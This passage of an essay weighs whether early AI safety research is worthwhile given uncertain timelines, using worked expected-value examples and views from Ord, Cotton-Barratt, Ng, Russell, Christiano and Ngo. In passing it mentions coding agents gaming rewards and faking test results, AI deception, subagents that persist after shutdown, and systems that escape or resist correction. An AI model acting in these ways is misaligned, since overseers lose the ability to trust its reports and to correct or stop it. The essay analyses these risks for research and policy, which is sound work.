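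The situation at the end of 2026 is therefore closer to continued disagreement than to an alarm. People are much less afraid of looking foolish than the students in the smoke-filled room were, but they still don't agree on how great the danger is or how to respond. Some of the most prominent warnings also come from people still building the systems they warn about, which makes it harder for others to judge how seriously to take those warnings.

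A warning that convinced everyone might still come too late. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If strong AI arrives in 2027, there would not be enough time to prepare them even if everyone agreed today, but an arrival in 2040 would leave enough time even after another decade of debate.

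## Is early research worth doing if the signal is weak?

If strong AI may arrive without a warning that convinces everyone, people have to decide whether to prepare while experts still disagree about the evidence. That decision depends on the strength of the signal, how bad a catastrophe would be, how much research would help and what it would cost. Research has to achieve something to be worth doing, however strong the signal is, but a weak signal can be enough to justify cheap research on a grave danger.

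In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) justify early research as a precaution. People prepare for disasters that have only a slight chance of happening, as when a city puts up earthquake-safe buildings although an earthquake is fairly unlikely. They thought AGI had more than a small chance of arriving and could be catastrophic if nobody knew how to control it. They also thought the research was worth doing because the question of how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves is scientifically interesting in its own right. That interest may attract good researchers, but it isn't a basis for deciding how much a government should spend.

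The comparison with earthquakes slightly overstates the case for AI research. Engineers have seen which buildings collapse, so a city can estimate how many lives a stronger frame would save. Nobody has such records for strong AI, and the usefulness of the research is itself a guess.

### A worked decision

Suppose there is a 5% chance that strong AI will arrive within ten years. Suppose also that a research programme would lower the chance of catastrophe, if strong AI does arrive, by one percentage point, from 10% to 9%. As a share of the loss that a catastrophe would cause, the expected benefit is

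0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

This overstates the case for starting now, because people could instead wait for a warning and then do the same research. If that would leave enough time in half of cases, starting now adds only

0.0005 × 0.5 = 0.00025

If progress in weak AI then raises the chance of strong AI arriving from 5% to 20%, both figures quadruple, to 0.002 and 0.001. That increase requires fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4.75. Weak evidence, with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the chance from 5% to only about 7%, and the gain from starting now to about 0.00037.

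All these numbers are invented, and changing any of them changes the answer in proportion.

| Chance of arrival | Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Cases in which waiting is too late | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 50% | 0.00025 |
| 20% | 1 point | 50% | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.1 point | 50% | 0.000025 |
| 5% | 1 point | 10% | 0.00005 |
| 20% | 0.1 point | 10% | 0.00002 |

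The last row describes someone who accepts the strong signal but has little faith in research and considerable faith in warnings. That person should expect less than a tenth of the benefit in the first row. So people who are impressed by AI progress can reasonably value early research less than people who are not. The most doubtful number is how much research reduces the chance of catastrophe, because nobody has measured this for any research programme.

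The guesses also depend on one another. If strong AI is coming sooner, a warning will leave less time, which favours starting now, but the research will also have less time to produce results. With a 20% chance of arrival and a 75% chance that waiting would be too late, the gain rises to 0.0015, but it falls back to 0.00075 if the shorter time halves what the research can achieve.

### When the work is worth most

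Researchers who wait will know more about the problem. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) calls this disadvantage of starting early "nearsightedness". Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that a different risk mattered more, that regulation was the better approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. A loss of that size is the difference between the first and third rows of the table.

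Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. It is better to find out soon that a field is going in the wrong direction, and skills are more useful to someone with a whole career ahead. An hour spent recruiting people, who then recruit others, might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in stages, each depending on the one before. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

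He expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, so he recommended building up people and resources first and leaving most specialist research until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether the risk was credible or would win academic respect for the subject.

This advice depends on having a long time to prepare. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that only people working today can address a risk that comes early, while many people will have a chance to work on one that comes late. He compared human-level AI arriving within 20 years with human-level AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 years of researchers' time to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000,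 so an extra year is worth more on the problem that will get less total attention.

To compare the value of extra work on the two scenarios, he multiplied three ratios. His colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and he used the medians. They thought "soon" was 0.22 times as likely as "later", that present work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times the resources:

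0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Extra work on the less likely scenario was therefore about three times as valuable. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work today attracts more work tomorrow, so that effort on both problems grows exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem had already received, and his colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable.

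The estimates came from between five and eight people and varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest guesses and 153 with the highest. The models can't show which scenario deserved more work, but they do show that low probability is a poor reason to ignore a scenario. Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid such work because they hate looking silly. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, anyone who prepares for it will seem to have wasted their time 99 times out of 100.

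His "soon" period ends in 2035, and many forecasters now expect strong AI before then. Ord has also shortened his forecast. His *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He compares governments that choose whichever plausible date they like best to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks waiting for certainty is no better, because by the time it comes there will probably be time only for a knee-jerk response.

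Ord still defends slow projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have influence keeps about 80% of its value. He wants governments and universities to hedge more against an early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting too heavily on one. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work on early scenarios has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected.

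### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, made the best-known objection to early research. In a 2015 interview with Splinter (*The case against killer robots*), he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs had by then been trained on nearly all the world's text that existed in both English and Chinese, yet they were still much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he was still using the Mars comparison in March 2016.

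The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the right time to start depends on both when the danger will come and how long preparation takes. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he asks whether people who detected a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to work on it. He also thinks the comparison with Mars is misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He considers the situation more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe. TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts another of his comparisons, in which aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

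These are good answers to the claim that strong AI is too far away to matter, but they are less convincing against Ng's other claim, that he could see no productive way to work on the problem. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers know roughly what it would take to change it, but in 2015 nobody knew what strong AI would look like. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared proposing specific safety mechanisms for AGI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He had no objection to raising awareness or exploring the possibilities.

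Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI safety researchers have already published a significant amount. This shows that people can do research before strong AI exists, but not that the research will help once it does. Language models are a better test of whether early research helps, because much of the early safety work came before anyone knew how important these models would be.

### What carried over to language models

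Everitt and colleagues finished their review in May 2018, shortly before OpenAI released its first GPT model. They listed the problems that appeared in several groups' research plans:

- giving a system the right goals, and making sure it keeps them
- getting it to cooperate when people try to correct it
- protecting it from attackers
- preventing fatal mistakes while it learns
- understanding its decisions
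- dealing with its effects on society.

Most of this list could still describe the field. It included "reward gaming", which is now a practical nuisance in coding agents. Protection from attackers also remains a problem. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models have become better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes, and that nobody has fully solved adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail. Companies now routinely run agents in teams, and Everitt and colleagues had already raised the less obvious worry that an AI might create "subagents" to help it, which would carry on after people had shut down the original.

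The early solutions have been less useful than the early list of problems. Much of the theory in the review concerned idealised agents. One line of work started from AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfectly intelligent agent, and asked how such an agent would behave if it could modify itself or interfere with its own reward. Another asked how an agent should reason about facts it could work out but hasn't yet, for example how it should bet on the 50th digit of π before calculating it. Some of the mathematics was impressive, but developers have made little use of it in training language models. A language model learns its behaviour from enormous amounts of text and later training, and nobody writes down the principles by which it decides. That theory could still become more useful, and the safety researcher Richard Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that he is excited about this kind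 of work as a way of aligning neural networks.

The clearest success is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People say which of a system's outputs they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and scores the system's attempts during training. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he first wrote about the approach in 2015, when most researchers he talked to thought that training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical. In 2017 he and his colleagues at OpenAI made it work on simple tasks. A first attempt with language models that year, using an older network design, was not promising enough to pursue, but a larger team succeeded in 2019.

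OpenAI soon used the method in its products. It trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, this way, and in tests people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger.

RLHF kept working after network designs changed because it requires only a system that produces outputs and people who can judge them. Safety work that assumes little about how a system works inside may therefore be a better choice when nobody knows what the system will be. This is easier to see now than it was in 2015, and one success doesn't show how often early research turns out to be useful. The working language model came only four years after Christiano's first article, so RLHF is also poor evidence that research can help with machines that are decades away.

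Christiano expects that most effective safety work will come when researchers have systems that are much closer to dangerous and can show interesting forms of reward hacking and deception. RLHF doesn't solve the problems that worried him most, such as how people can judge actions whose consequences they don't understand. He valued it partly because researchers had to try the simple method before they could study where it fails. One answer in *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research* similarly suggests that early algorithms will mainly help researchers develop later ones faster and gain practice. If so, most of the benefit of early work is the kind of self-improvement that Ord recommended.

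### Did safety research speed up the race?

A method that makes AI do what people want also makes it easier to sell. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that researchers trying to make AI safe played a major part in making it more powerful at all three leading companies. Dario Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, justified building larger language models partly by arguing that safety research needed them. Another OpenAI team taught a model to browse the web, partly in the hope that this would make it more honest. That project led directly to ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI.

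Christiano makes what he calls a wild guess that his work from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI a few days closer. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF and had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, which is 2–5% of the commenter's guess for total investment ($200 billion to $500 billion). Someone estimated in a reply that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

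In the worked example, a 5% chance of strong AI over ten years, spread evenly, is half a percentage point a year. If the research also brings strong AI forward by one year, the chance of arrival within the ten years rises to 5.5%. The chance of catastrophe in that period is then 5.5% × 9%, or 0.495%, compared with 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, without the research. The earlier arrival therefore removes nine-tenths of the research's benefit, whereas bringing strong AI forward by one week would remove only about 2%. So early research is still worth doing if Christiano's guess is roughly right, but hardly worth doing if the true figure is close to a year.

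Christiano also says that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later. That weakens the claim that his work made AI safer as much as it weakens the charge that he sped up the race. He can fairly answer that having a method a few years earlier is useful, but speeding up the race by a few years would also matter.

Ngo objects mainly to how people justified speeding up AI, and doesn't claim to know that it has been bad for the world. Some argued, for example, that using up the easy improvements now would make later progress slower and less dangerous. He points out that researchers can always defend speeding up their own part of AI by assuming that something else will limit progress. That is a good reason to distrust safety arguments from people who would be building more powerful models anyway, but it applies much less to someone who measures how often existing models cheat.

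Publicity could also backfire. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously among strategies that may repeat earlier mistakes. An official convinced that strong AI is near and immensely powerful might fund safety research, or might decide to build it before China does.

### Small chances of enormous losses

Another objection is that a large enough loss can make any precaution look worthwhile, however unlikely the danger. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that people can defend every additional safety measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The problem is worst when the loss includes everyone who might ever live. If that is a trillion people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them is worth as much as saving 1,000 lives, and people could claim such a chance for almost any project.

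Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations of this kind give values that are far too high because they consider risk over the whole of the future rather than over a particular period, ignore other dangers, and neglect how populations grow and shrink. To illustrate the second mistake, suppose humanity survives strong AI but then faces a 20% chance of extinction from other causes in every century. It would survive only four more centuries on average, not the millions of years that the calculation may assume. People who believe the world is very dangerous should therefore put a lower value on removing any single danger.

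The case for early AI research can be made without counting future generations. If a catastrophe would kill the roughly eight billion people alive today, the gain of 0.00025 in the first row of the table would save two million lives in expectation. But if all three guesses behind that gain are ten times too high, the figure falls to 2,000. Precaution is easy to justify for two million lives, but whether it is justified for 2,000 depends on the cost.

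A 5% chance of strong AI is also not tiny. The objection applies better to the chance that a research programme will make the difference, which is one in 2,000 in the worked example and much smaller for any single researcher. That is a reason to ask how a project would reduce the danger, and not to fund it if nobody can explain how.

### Evidence and policy

Research usually does little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but laws can do a lot. In 2025, researchers and officials argued over how far AI policy should be "evidence-based". Both sides wanted evidence but disagreed about what governments should do before they had it. People who favoured a high standard of proof feared that speculation would lead to bad rules. Their critics replied that evidence of a new danger is often scarce because nobody has had to collect it, so demanding proof first can delay measures that would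 produce it.

Sarma and colleagues describe the harms of acting too late and too early. If strong AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If governments regulate too early, compliance costs may favour large companies over start-ups, and the rules may hold back open models and defensive uses of AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that the harms of early regulation are easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

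One proposal is that governments use different evidence for different decisions. On security, they should respond when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern even if nobody sells it. On employment, they can wait to see which jobs disappear, provided they have already set up ways to help people. They should keep supporting AI research and training under any forecast.

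This division is sensible and settles part of the 2025 dispute. Testing models and recording their failures is much less burdensome than restricting them, and it produces the evidence needed to decide on restrictions. But the division is less helpful for a danger that would be irreversible by the time anyone could demonstrate it, such as a system that people could no longer correct.

### Danger without generality

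Some dangers don't depend on strong AI. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that only general AI could escape human control, but argues that a malicious expert could make a new biological weapon with a model that was good at biology and poor at everything else. A model that was good only at hacking could carry out damaging attacks on a large scale. Because AI abilities are so uneven, the article expects the first society-wide dangers to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest.

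GPT-6 Astra fits this description fairly well. It crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity while it was still failing most of the office tasks in AutomationBench. People could worry about what a hacker might do with it without first deciding whether it was a step towards strong AI.

The case for studying narrow dangers relies much less on the argument from weak AI. A new AI record at hacking is direct evidence about hacking, whether or not strong AI is near. In the worked example, the chance that the dangerous system will arrive rises from 5% to 100%, because the system already exists. Research that lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 0.05 percentage points is then worth 0.0005 of the loss, as much as the original programme, and that value doesn't depend on a forecast. An attack by a narrow system would probably do less damage than a loss of control over strong AI, so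 the two losses may not be equal. Even so, someone who thinks strong AI is a fantasy can support much of the same research.

### Present harms and resilience

Effort spent on the risks of future machines might do more good elsewhere. In the interview about Mars, Ng said the bigger worry was that AI would displace workers faster than earlier machines displaced farm and factory workers. The harms have since become more varied. *AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025) describes AI-assisted crime, deception and emergent misalignment as increasingly visible.

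Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that people don't have to choose between present harms and future risks, because building safe machines would help with many of the problems that sceptics put first. That is true of some research, but a researcher who spends a year on AIXI can't spend the same year on fraud. Suppose that a programme against present harms would reliably save 10,000 lives for the same cost as the research in the worked example. The programme would do far less good than the research if the research is worth two million lives, but five times as much good if the research is worth 2,000. Anyone choosing between them has to decide how far to trust the guesses behind those estimates of the research's value.

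The choice is easier when one project helps with both current and future systems. A company that stops its coding agents from faking test results helps its customers now and learns something about reward hacking that may apply to stronger systems. In 2016, a White House committee hoped that work on existing systems would be the best preparation for later ones, and it was largely right about problems like this.

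Some of the work Christiano recommends is meant to address problems that weak and strong AI share. He wants researchers to train models to give correct answers to questions that their human judges can't easily check, and to look for cases in which a model seems to have information that its answers leave out. Both problems affect people who use AI for medical or legal advice today, and both would be much more serious if the system were better than its overseers at everything. Researchers can also check their results while there are still experts who know the correct answers.

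Building societal resilience is another way to prepare without settling the forecast. It means making society better able to withstand harm from any source, for instance by repairing software quickly, keeping hospitals running when their computers fail, and detecting outbreaks of disease early. These measures would help against human criminals and natural epidemics even if strong AI never came. They would do much less against a system that could find ways around every defence, so they can't replace research on control.

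Resilience also takes time to build. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years to legislate and set up. A government that starts only after mass unemployment arrives will leave people without protection when they most need it.
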